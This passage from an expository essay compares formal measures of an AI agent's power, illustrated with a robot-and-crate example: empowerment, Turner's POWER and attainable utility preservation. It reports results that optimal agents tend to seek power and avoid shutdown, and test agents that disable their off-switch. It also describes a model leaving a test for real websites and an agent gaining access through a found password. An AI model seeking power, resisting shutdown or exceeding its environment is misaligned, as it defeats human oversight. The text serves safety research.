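| Owner sells bread at the old wage | Strike-breakers | Strikers | Strikers, families, café | Strike-breakers |
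| Robot moves the crate by conveyor | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Robot moves the crate by worker | The worker | Nobody | Perhaps the worker | The worker |

The worker in the warehouse is more like Carl than like the strikers. He carries the crate because the robot signalled, and no one has to overcome any resistance. A definition of power that required resistance would therefore not distinguish him from the conveyor belt, even though he is the only person in the example whom anyone has power over.

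### Measuring the genus does not identify the species

Even if Morriss, Allen and the later Lukes are right that power-over is a species of power-to, a good measure of power-to need not also measure power-over. Similarly, we can weigh an animal accurately without learning whether it is a cat or a dog, since a large cat and a small dog can both weigh five kilograms.

Changes in measured power-to are no more informative. If an AI system's total doubles, the system may have better machines or more people who do as it asks. Anyone worried about control over people would want to know which, and the total alone doesn't show this.

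A measure of the power to bring about outcomes can still set a limit on power over people, since an agent that can bring about no outcomes cannot get anyone to do anything. This holds only if the measure counts people's actions as outcomes. A measure that counts only a final result, such as deaths from the plague, can give a score of zero to a king whom everybody obeys, if his orders cannot change the number of deaths.

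The other views of power do not avoid this problem. If Pitkin and Wartenberg are right that power to act and power over people are different concepts, there is even less reason to expect a measure of one to capture the other. If Pansardi is right that they are two aspects of the same social facts, a figure for the outcome obtained may still leave out whose incentives changed. And if all social power is power over people, the robot with the worker has some social power and the robot with the conveyor has none, so a formula that gives both the same number is not measuring social power.

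To distinguish power over people from other kinds of power to bring about outcomes, a measure needs at least information about which parts of the environment are agents, and what those agents would have done if the powerful agent had wanted something else or had left them alone. The transition probabilities in the crate example include neither, and the worker appears in them only as a probability of 0.9.

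## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can determine what follows

Empowerment measures, in bits, how far an agent's actions can determine what happens later. The word refers here only to this quantity, not to gaining power in the ordinary sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005) because they wanted one quantity that any animal or robot could try to increase when it had no particular task. A bacterium surrounded by sugar lives longer and can reach more places, a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and a person with money has more options of most kinds. They summed up their advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

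Counting an agent's available actions would be too crude a measure of its control. As Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, an agent with a hundred actions has no control if it perceives the same result whichever one it takes. The same action can also have different results on different occasions, as the robot's signal does in the crate example. A measure of control therefore has to count distinguishable results and deduct for unreliability. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to study communication, can do both.

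### Mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and N equally likely outcomes have log2 N bits. If the outcomes are not equally likely, we multiply each outcome's probability p by log2(1/p) and add the results. For a crate that goes to one side with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.1, this gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. This is less than the entropy of a fair coin toss because the crate's direction is easier to predict.

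Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the robot's signal A and the crate's final position S, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the entropy of the crate's position and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains, on average, once we know the signal. In the crate example the remaining entropy is always 0.469 bits, since either signal leaves a 0.9 chance of one side and a 0.1 chance of the other. But H(S) depends on how often the robot sends each signal:

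| How often the robot signals "left" | Chance that the crate ends on the left | Entropy of the crate's position | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.90 | 0.469 bits | 0 bits |
| 80% of the time | 0.74 | 0.827 bits | 0.358 bits |
| Half the time | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |

If the robot always signals "left", learning the signal tells us nothing new, so the mutual information is zero.

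Shannon called any link between a sender and a receiver a channel. Its capacity is the highest mutual information the sender can achieve by varying how often it uses each signal. LNTwww's *Exercise 3.10Z*, a worked problem in communications engineering, shows that a two-signal channel with an error rate of 0.1 has a capacity of 0.531 bits, which the sender reaches by using both signals equally often. But if one signal fails 1 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, the capacity is 0.578 bits, which the sender reaches by using the more reliable signal 55 per cent of the time.

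### The definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treat the agent as the sender and its own future as the receiver. Suppose the agent is in state s and is about to take n actions. Write Aⁿ for the sequence of actions and S′ for the state after the last of them. The agent's n-step empowerment in s is

E(s) = max I(Aⁿ; S′ | s),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action sequence. In other words, we consider every possible way of picking the actions at random, calculate the mutual information for each, and keep the highest figure.

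Empowerment measures a capacity rather than a record of use because it takes a maximum. A robot that has signalled "left" all year has a record with zero mutual information, but its empowerment was 0.531 bits throughout. As Klyubin and colleagues put it, empowerment quantifies "what the agent can potentially do, not what it actually does." Because it is dispositional, it avoids the exercise fallacy. It also avoids the vehicle fallacy, since an extra motor or a larger budget doesn't increase empowerment unless it changes what the agent can bring about.

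The maximising distribution is used only to score the state. An agent with 0.531 bits of empowerment doesn't have to toss a coin before each signal, and if an agent tries to stay in highly empowered states, its actions will usually follow a quite different distribution.

The probabilities in the definition must also describe what would happen if the agent chose freely. Observed correlations are not enough to establish this, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in an introduction to the measure, also called *Empowerment*. Suppose the robot and the worker follow the same printed timetable, and the worker never looks at the signal. The signals match the crates perfectly, and the mutual information calculated from a log with equal numbers of each signal would be 1 bit. But the robot's empowerment is zero, because the worker would stick to the timetable even if the robot departed from it.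 Similarly, Dahl's drivers would have kept to the right without his command.

Taking the maximum over everything an agent could do can overstate its power. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* observes that anybody could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing certain fairly short strings of characters into a computer. Nobody can work out which strings these are, yet channel capacity counts that money as already within reach. Philosophers of ability face the same puzzle about a person in front of a safe who can turn the dial to any number but doesn't know the combination. The essay suggests counting only the states that an agent could realistically compute how to reach.

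### Reachable cells in a grid

When actions have no random effects, empowerment can be calculated by counting the states an agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an infinite square grid, where at each step it could move to one of four neighbouring cells or stay put. The agent's actions fully determine its final position, so the mutual information between the two is highest when all k reachable cells are equally likely, which gives log2 k bits.

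Empowerment here is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells an agent can reach, so each extra bit means twice as many cells. On an open grid, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which gives 5 cells (2.32 bits) in one step and 61 cells (5.93 bits) in five. An agent in a closed space of two cells has 1 bit however many steps it takes, and an agent that cannot move has 0 bits, because it can reach only one cell.

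They also put the agent in a maze of a hundred cells. With five steps, its empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). Cells with high empowerment also tended to be closer, on average, to the rest of the maze, although nobody had told the agent that central positions were useful. Salge and colleagues caution that this link between local options and global position cannot hold everywhere, because the world may be completely different just beyond the agent's horizon.

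### The crate

In the crate example the robot takes one action, so its empowerment is the capacity of a binary symmetric channel with an error rate of 0.1, which is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The score is the same with the conveyor and with the worker, so having a person follow the robot's orders makes no difference. The robot would have one bit of empowerment if the crate always went where the robot signalled, and zero bits if the signal had no effect on the crate.

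Disobedience need not change the capacity either. Suppose a contrary worker does the opposite of what the robot signals nine times in ten. The error rate is 0.9, but the capacity is still 0.531 bits because, as LNTwww explains, such a channel only renames the signals. A robot that knows the worker's habit can signal "right" whenever it wants the crate on the left. The robot's imperative control, in Weber's terms, has fallen sharply, since the worker obeys with a probability of only 0.1, but it can still determine where the crate goes as well as before.

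The robot needs to know which kind of worker it has. If half of all workers are contrary and the robot cannot tell which, it succeeds only half the time, as it did under Dowding's definition, and its empowerment is zero. If it can tell them apart, its empowerment is 0.531 bits with each kind. Salge and colleagues describe the general rule that knowing more about the current state of the world can raise average empowerment but never lower it. The calculation is the same for a warehouse where an electrician has wired half of the conveyors backwards, so the effect of the robot's knowledge on its empowerment does not depend on people being involved.

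### Leaving out goals and their worth

The definition doesn't refer to what the agent wants or to whether one outcome is better than another. Klyubin and colleagues thought the measure's greatest strength was that nobody has to assign a meaning to the states. The same formula applies to a bacterium and a bank customer, and in this respect it resembles Morriss's definition of power as a capacity to effect outcomes.

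Empowerment counts trivial differences as much as important ones. A prisoner with ten light switches in his cell can produce 1,024 patterns of light, which is 10 bits. A prisoner who has no switches but can open the cell door has only 1 bit if the horizon ends before he can walk anywhere, though most prisoners would rather have the door. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that when an AI assistant chooses an interface for a person, the one with the highest empowerment can offer unlimited influence over details that are irrelevant to all of the person's possible goals, while an interface that lets the person reach every one of those goals scores arbitrarily lower.

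More options often help, whatever one's goals are, and in simulations of random environments, empowerment correlated with a measure based on attaining goals. But the measures agreed on which state was best only about half the time. The simulations deliberately excluded the kind of case constructed in the proof, so the disagreement doesn't depend on contrived interfaces.

### The horizon and the choice of state

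A longer horizon would raise the empowerment of the prisoner who can open his door, since the corridor leads to many places. Empowerment can change greatly with the horizon n, and no single value of n is correct. With one step, an agent in a small room can score as high as an agent in an open field, because neither can reach a wall. With a hundred steps, an agent in the hundred-cell maze can reach any cell from any other, so all positions score log2 100 = 6.64 bits and the measure no longer distinguishes them. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all situations look alike to an agent that can do everything.

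The original definition also fixes all n actions in advance. According to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), Philippe Capdepuy extended the measure in 2011 so that later actions could respond to what the agent had observed. This version uses directed information, a form of mutual information for channels with feedback. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) generalised it further in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. They found that an agent's plasticity, their term for how much its observations can influence its behaviour, equals the empowerment of its environment.

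Empowerment also depends on which variables someone chooses to count as the later state. Klyubin and colleagues showed this by adding a box to their open grid. A fixed box blocked some of the agent's moves and slightly lowered its five-step empowerment near the box. A box that the agent could push raised it from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, because the agent could now bring about different combinations of its own position and the box's. The increase disappeared if the agent's sensor did not register the box, even though the agent could still push it.

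They defined the later state by what the agent's own sensors register. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points to a weakness in this choice. An agent in a text-based world could score almost the maximum with a command that repeats whatever it types, and a mirror would do much the same for a robot with a camera. Many later researchers therefore measure the channel from actions to the state of the world. They must then choose how much of the world to include, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a matrix that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control.

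The choice of what the state records also matters in the crate example. Suppose the worker always hears the signal correctly and all the errors are disobedience. If the state records what he heard as well as where the crate ended up, the robot's empowerment rises from 0.531 bits to 1 bit, because what he heard always matches the signal. A conveyor with an indicator lamp that always shows the signal it received would also give 1 bit, so the increase does not reflect anything specific to a person. A measure based on a channel that ends in another agent's actions would be of a different kind.

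### Computing and estimating it

For small problems, the standard way to calculate empowerment is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then measures how far each sequence's results differ from the average, raises the probability of the sequences that differ most, and repeats until the empowerment estimate stops changing. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of available actions. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the algorithm as too slow for a robot to use while operating.

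A robot arm that moved continuously and without error could stop at infinitely many distinguishable points, so its empowerment would be infinite. Researchers get a finite number by adding noise, which makes very close results indistinguishable, but the number then depends on how much noise they add. *C-STEP* (2026), which uses empowerment to make learning safer for mobile robots, argues that for agents with deterministic dynamics, the amount of noise doesn't affect which states have the highest empowerment.

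Most estimates for learning agents leave out the maximization. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the capacity, from effective empowerment, the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows. Effective empowerment is never higher than potential empowerment and can be far lower. The robot that always signals "left" has 0.531 bits of potential empowerment and zero effective empowerment. A low estimate of effective empowerment may mean that the agent has few options or that it has many and doesn't use them, so treating the estimate as a measure of the agent's power would be an instance of the exercise fallacy.

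Garg and colleagues developed the first method for estimating potential empowerment from recorded data, without letting the agent try things out. The program learns fifty "skills", or distinct ways of behaving, and predicts where each would lead. It adjusts them to make their futures as easy to tell apart as possible, then estimates how much a future state reveals about which skill produced it. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot scored highest at the two junctions and low in dead ends. When the robot had a ball, its score rose as it approached the ball, fell sharply when it kicked the ball away, and rose again when it caught up. A robot arm's score fell while it held a block in the air, since it had to keep its gripper closed to retain control of the block. These results are plausible, but Garg and colleagues couldn't check them against the true values, which nobody can compute in such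 environments.

### Empowerment in learning agents

Empowerment is most often used as a reward for agents that have little or no other reward to learn from. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related use, skill discovery, in which an agent practises behaviours that an observer could tell apart by their results and can later use them for new tasks.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent rewarded directly for empowerment may stay in a small area where it can switch between many states. Garg and colleagues avoided this by rewarding the highest empowerment reached at any point in an attempt, so an agent lost nothing by moving on. With this bonus, agents learned faster or did better in five combinations of task and dataset, including some that involved moving a cube or navigating a maze, and did about as well as without it in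 the others.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the measure to evaluate agents rather than to train them. Its program, EELMA, estimates the effective empowerment of AI agents that read and write text. In a small text-based grid, agents scored lowest when immovable boxes enclosed them, higher when there was a way out, and higher still when they could push the boxes. In three of four areas of a web-browsing test, models with higher empowerment earned more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94.

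In the exceptions, models scored higher through actions that had real effects but served no purpose, like flipping the prisoner's light switches. On tasks set in a copy of the website Reddit, the model Qwen2.5 scored high while failing them, because in 40 per cent of its attempts it went to real websites outside the test. In a retail customer-service test that all the models nearly always failed, the weaker ones scored higher because they made up a variety of invalid commands and got a variety of error messages back.

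EELMA did detect one kind of gain in power that matters for safety. Song and colleagues set up a shop's administration site where an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do anything else. Entering valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and entering invalid ones scored −0.094. (Scores can be negative because EELMA only approximates mutual information, which is never negative.) Morriss would call the agent's gain one of ableness, because the password gave it access to more of the site but no new skill. A monitor could look for such jumps without a list of forbidden actions.

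A manager's password would probably produce a similar jump in empowerment if the site passed the agent's instructions to warehouse staff instead of machines. Song and colleagues say that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. That is true only of influence that never affects the states the measure covers. Influence that does affect them, as when the worker carries the crate to the side the robot signalled, adds to the total like any other effect.

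## POWER: how well an agent could do on average across possible goals

Empowerment counts outcomes whether or not anyone would want them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from goals instead, defining power as the ability to achieve a range of them. Its measure, POWER, is roughly how well an agent in a given state could do, on average, at a goal picked at random. In a 2020 talk, lead author Alexander Turner likened his idea of power to the "dispositional power-to notion" in the literature.

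### The definition

A goal here is a reward function R, which gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. An agent's total is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its face value, and a reward two steps away for 0.81. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the highest expected total that any policy can achieve from state s, including the reward for being in s now. POWER is then

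POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution, which somebody has to choose. We find the best policy for each goal separately and only then take the average. In other words, the agent knows its goal, and only the person measuring its power does not. Because the formula uses the best available policy and ignores what the agent actually does, it avoids the exercise fallacy.

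Turner and colleagues define POWER as the average of V* with two corrections. First, they subtract R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can no longer affect it. Second, they multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, because the total otherwise grows without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that gets a reward of 0.5 at every step has a total of 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, though it controls no more in the second case. The weights on future rewards (γ, γ², γ³ and so on) add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the multiplication turns the total into a weighted average of future rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

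The simplest distribution gives each state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 0.5. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in will pick the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.

POWER also depends on how much the future matters. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal explanation of the theory, describes a deal between two roommates in which one chooses today's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they will live next year. The first roommate gains POWER if γ is close to 0, and the second does if γ is close to 1.

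The discount rate plays a similar role to the horizon in empowerment, but it reduces the weight of the distant future gradually. Turner and colleagues think this makes POWER the better measure. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. In another, two buildings each have two rooms downstairs and two upstairs. In the first building, both lower rooms have stairs to both upper rooms, while in the second, each lower room leads to only one upper room. An agent that visits one room per floor has 1 bit of empowerment in both buildings, whether the horizon is one step or two. But POWER is higher in the first building, because only there can the agent always visit both its favourite lower room and its favourite upper room.

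### The crate

To apply the formula to the crate example, suppose the crate stays where it lands and the robot keeps receiving the reward for that side. The rewards for the two sides are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the better side is worth 2/3 on average and the worse side 1/3. The robot signals the better side and gets it with probability 0.9:

POWER = 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.633.

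This is the same for every discount rate, because nothing changes after the first move. A robot whose signal had no effect would have a POWER of 0.5, and one whose signal always worked would have 0.667.

The calculation uses only the transition probabilities and the rewards, so the robot's POWER is the same, 0.633, with the conveyor as with the worker. As with empowerment, a contrary worker doesn't change this value, as long as the robot knows his habit.

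The POWER figure tracks how much the robot's choice matters. It lies 80 per cent of the way from no control to perfect control, and the signal changes the probability of each outcome by 0.8. The robot's power over the worker was also 0.8 on Kim and colleagues' index. But the robot with the conveyor gets the same POWER score without having power over anybody.

Once the crate has landed, the robot's POWER drops to 0.5, whichever side it landed on, so an agent can lose power by using it. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* compares this to money, which people mostly acquire to spend.

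### Why more options mean more POWER

The main theorem about POWER is that a state with more options has at least as much of it for most goals. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with a small environment of eight states. From the starting state, an agent can shut down, go left or go right. If it shuts down, it stays in a single state forever. Left and right each lead through an entrance to a pair of states. In the right-hand pair, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left-hand pair, it can stay in only one, and if it visits the other it has to come back at the next step. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the figures are:

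| Where the agent is | What it can do | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Stay there | 0.5 |
| Left, in the state where it can stay | Stay, or go back and forth | 0.588 |
| Right, in either state of the pair | Stay in either | 0.667 |

This order seems right, but other distributions of goals can reverse it. If the only possible goal is to be shut down, with a reward of 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, POWER is 1 in the shutdown state and 0 on the right.

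The theorem avoids this problem by counting a goal's permutations, which are all the goals made by shuffling the same rewards among the states. A goal with a single reward of 1 has eight permutations, one for each state that could hold the reward. Shutdown has more POWER than the right-hand state for one of these, the right-hand state has more for two, and they tie at zero for the other five. Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote, which the right-hand state wins two to one.

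Shutdown can't win such a vote, whatever rewards we start with. If a goal gives shutdown more POWER than the right-hand state, swapping the two states' rewards gives the right-hand state more, because the agent can stay there just as it can stay shut down. So every vote for shutdown is matched by a different vote for the right-hand state, which may also get extra votes because the agent can move from it to a second state.

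In general, state A has at least as much POWER as state B for most goals, at any discount rate, if A's options include a copy of B's. An option is a complete course the future could take, described by how often the agent would visit each state. A copy is the same set of options after swapping the labels of some pairs of states. Turner told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that this condition requires "a precise kind of similarity" between two parts of the environment, and real situations will seldom match so exactly.

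"Most" is also only a count of shuffled goals, each weighted equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some goals may be more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we can therefore learn little from such counts about how an actual agent will behave.

### Having POWER and seeking it

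Turner and colleagues prove that, under further symmetry conditions, the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for most goals. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals if there are several other states in which the agent could end up staying.

Gaining POWER is not always the best move. Turner gave AXRP the example of someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. They could spend a turn upgrading their device to reach that place too, which would raise their POWER, but for most destinations it is better to go there directly. In a formal example of such a detour, Turner and colleagues calculate that an action leading to a POWER of 0.75 is best for only a third of goals, while one leading to 0.667 is best for the rest.

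Turner later lost confidence in what these results imply for real systems. In 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. His objection undermines predictions about what AI systems will try to do, but it does less damage to POWER as a description of what a system can do, which doesn't depend on how the system got its goals.

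One problem with POWER, which empowerment shares, is that it counts policies the agent could never find. In his talk, TurnTrout described a person whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. The person's POWER is probably still high, because some bizarre series of twitches might incapacitate anyone who saw it, and an optimal policy would begin with those twitches. He suggested asking instead how well the person could actually do, given how people learn and plan.

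Turner and colleagues turn this into a formula by replacing the best policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows about. They imagine an environment with five possible final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 0.5, one that has found the three easy states scores 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 0.833. An agent can therefore gain power in this sense just by learning. The correction makes no difference to the crate example as long as the robot knows what its two signals do.

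### Which goals to average over

An audience member at the talk, habryka, raised the more basic objection that taking an average requires deciding how much weight to give each goal. If we sampled only very strange goals, such as wanting to be unable to do anything, agents would want to shut themselves off. TurnTrout replied that in a system with finitely many states, we can use the distribution that assumes the least, or at least one that treats all states alike, and that this gives "a neutrality" that requires little information about which goals are reasonable.

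The crate example shows how much depends on this choice:

| Distribution of goals | POWER of the robot | POWER if the signal had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform reward for each side | 0.633 | 0.5 |
| Reward of 1 for one side and 0 for the other, either way round with equal probability | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The same uniform reward for both sides | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three distributions treat left and right alike, but this neutrality doesn't determine how much the agent is likely to care which side the crate ends up on, and the distributions differ in that respect.

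A neutral distribution also makes POWER overvalue trivial options, as empowerment does. The prisoner with ten switches can produce 1,024 patterns of light. If each pattern has its own random reward, his POWER is 0.999, compared with 0.667 for a prisoner who can only choose whether his door is open or shut. To avoid this, we have to decide which goals matter and give less weight to goals about light patterns. POWER could compare Russell's two artists only after somebody had decided how much weight to give to good pictures and how much to wealth.

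Like empowerment, POWER depends on what the states record. Suppose the robot's signal has no effect on the crate, but the final state includes which signal it sent. There are now four final states, each with its own random reward, and the robot's POWER rises from 0.5 to 0.617 because some goals now depend on the signal itself.

The permutation theorem is a better answer to habryka than the appeal to neutrality. Turner's early results assumed independent rewards with the same distribution in every state, but the theorems no longer need this assumption, according to a 2021 note in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. When one state's options include a copy of another's, we can say which has more POWER for most goals without choosing a distribution. POWER values, and comparisons between states whose options do not match in this way, still depend on the distribution chosen.

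### Ranking positions without a number

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares an agent's positions by the lotteries available in each, rather than by an average over goals. A lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. An agent has at least as much power in position A as in position B if it can bring about in A every lottery it could bring about in B, and strictly more if it can also bring about others that it couldn't in B.

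In the crate example, the robot can give the left side any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, because it can choose between its signals at random. A robot whose signal always worked could choose any probability from 0 to 1, and one whose signal did nothing could produce only a single probability. The relation ranks the robot whose signal always works highest and the one whose signal does nothing lowest. It treats the robot with the conveyor and the robot with the worker as equal, because their sets of lotteries are identical.

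Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers strictly more lotteries, if it maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. But few real choices have this form, because most open some possibilities and close others. For example, if one robot can give the left side any probability from 0 to 0.6 and another can give it any probability from 0.4 to 1, each has lotteries that the other lacks. Tarsney also gives a broader version of the relation that allows outcomes to be relabelled, and the two robots are equal under that version.

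Even that leaves many positions unranked. Suppose an employer is about to post a worker to one of four cities at random. In one position, the worker can veto a city, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the other, she can name a favourite, which gives that city a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. If she would be happy in any city but one, the veto guarantees that she will be happy, while naming a favourite gives her a 5/6 chance. If she would be happy in only one city, her chance is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the favourite.

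Tarsney uses a general form of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions can predict which one an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. However the cities are shuffled, the veto is better for every easy-to-please goal of this kind and the favourite is better for every hard-to-please one. With independent uniform rewards, the average result is exactly 0.6 in both positions, so they tie on this measure. A distribution with more easy-to-please goals would favour the veto. POWER always produces a ranking because choosing a distribution settles questions like this one.

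The gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power has every lottery available, so no expected utility maximiser would prefer another position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. If future AI systems have a good chance of getting it, most goals will give them some reason to try, unless they would have to sacrifice a lot or can already expect to do very well without it. If they instead operate among many rivals, where gaining power is risky and means giving other things up, the ranking may predict little about their behaviour.

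Absolute power in this sense does not require force. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested something else, the others would defer. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings, just as someone alone with a perfectly reliable pizza machine would.

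## Attainable utility preservation: penalising changes in what an AI could achieve

A reward usually describes a task and little else. Designers may reward a factory robot for assembling widgets without mentioning spilled paint, broken machines or injured workers, and they cannot list every possible accident in advance. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) instead proposed penalising the robot for changes in its own abilities. A robot that breaks a machine can no longer make what the machine made, so the accident changes what the robot could achieve, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

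An agent's attainable utility for a goal is how well it could achieve that goal from its current state if it tried. POWER averages attainable utility over many goals, whereas attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much each action changes it, counting gains as well as losses. Turner's original post on AUP, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, classes painting cars pink as low impact and filling the universe with pink cars as high impact, because that would leave little else possible. Developing a powerful, widely applicable algorithm is also high impact, because it helps with almost any goal.

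### The formula

Designers supply a main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Write Q_i(s, a) for the most the agent could expect to collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The agent learns from a reduced reward,

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

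where both sums run over the auxiliary goals. The agent never pursues these goals, which serve only to measure how much an action changes what it could do.

The sum in the denominator, which measures what the agent could attain after doing nothing, is the scale factor. Without it, doubling every auxiliary reward would double the measured changes, even though no action had become more drastic. λ sets how much the penalty counts against the task. Suppose reaching a goal earns 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then achieve nothing further, so the fraction equals 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful.

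### Why compare with doing nothing?

Turner and colleagues considered two other baselines. The first, the starting state, would penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The second, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, gives the agent an incentive to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from the rubbish would keep being penalised for as long as the vase survived, so it might collect the reward and then throw the vase away. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of a machine that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have. AUP avoids this by comparing, at every step, acting now with doing nothing now.

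The stepwise comparison causes a different problem, which Filan also raised. For example, an agent might leave a house on a windy day, when the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door counts as a change and incurs a penalty. Turner replied that he didn't yet know how to keep the benefits of the stepwise comparison without this problem.

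AUP penalises gains in attainable utility as well as losses because of cases like shutdown. If engineers are about to switch an agent off, doing nothing will leave it unable to achieve anything, while hiding from them would raise its attainable utility for almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would allow it to hide. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a later method that uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes, so the same objection applies to that method.

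### Tests in small grids

The first experiments used five tiny grids in which an agent had up to 20 steps to complete a task worth 1 point. If the agent caused a particular side effect, Turner and colleagues recorded a 2-point penalty that it could not see. They gave AUP 30 auxiliary goals, each with a random reward between 0 and 1 for every state, and set λ to 0.67. The full version planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. They compared this version with an ordinary learner, with altered versions of AUP, and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

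| Side effect to avoid | Methods that failed |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Ordinary learner |
| Bumping into a human who paces back and forth | Ordinary learner |
| Disabling the off-switch | Ordinary learner, relative reachability, AUP without planning, AUP with the starting-state baseline, AUP penalising only losses |
| Saving a vase and then putting it back on the belt to break | Relative reachability, AUP with the never-acted baseline |
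| Stopping a pallet on its way to a human | AUP with the starting-state baseline |

Full AUP passed all five tests. The version without planning disabled its off-switch because it compared doing so with only one step of doing nothing. If an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty is 1 when it should be about 250. Planning ahead fixes this because the comparison then covers nine steps of doing nothing, which end in shutdown.

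In the grid with the pacing human, the agent removed the human if it touched them. It learned to avoid this because its random goals assigned rewards to whole states, which included the human's position. It would have avoided removing a pacing machine for the same reason.

### SafeLife and later work

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells. It earned nothing from fragile green patterns, and the side-effect score measured how much it disturbed them.

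This experiment used only one auxiliary goal. A program used 100,000 steps of random exploration to learn to compress the game screen into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to predict how much of this reward it could attain, and then 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty. This version of the formula has no scale factor and multiplies λ by the average change across auxiliary goals. The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without any penalty.

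| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

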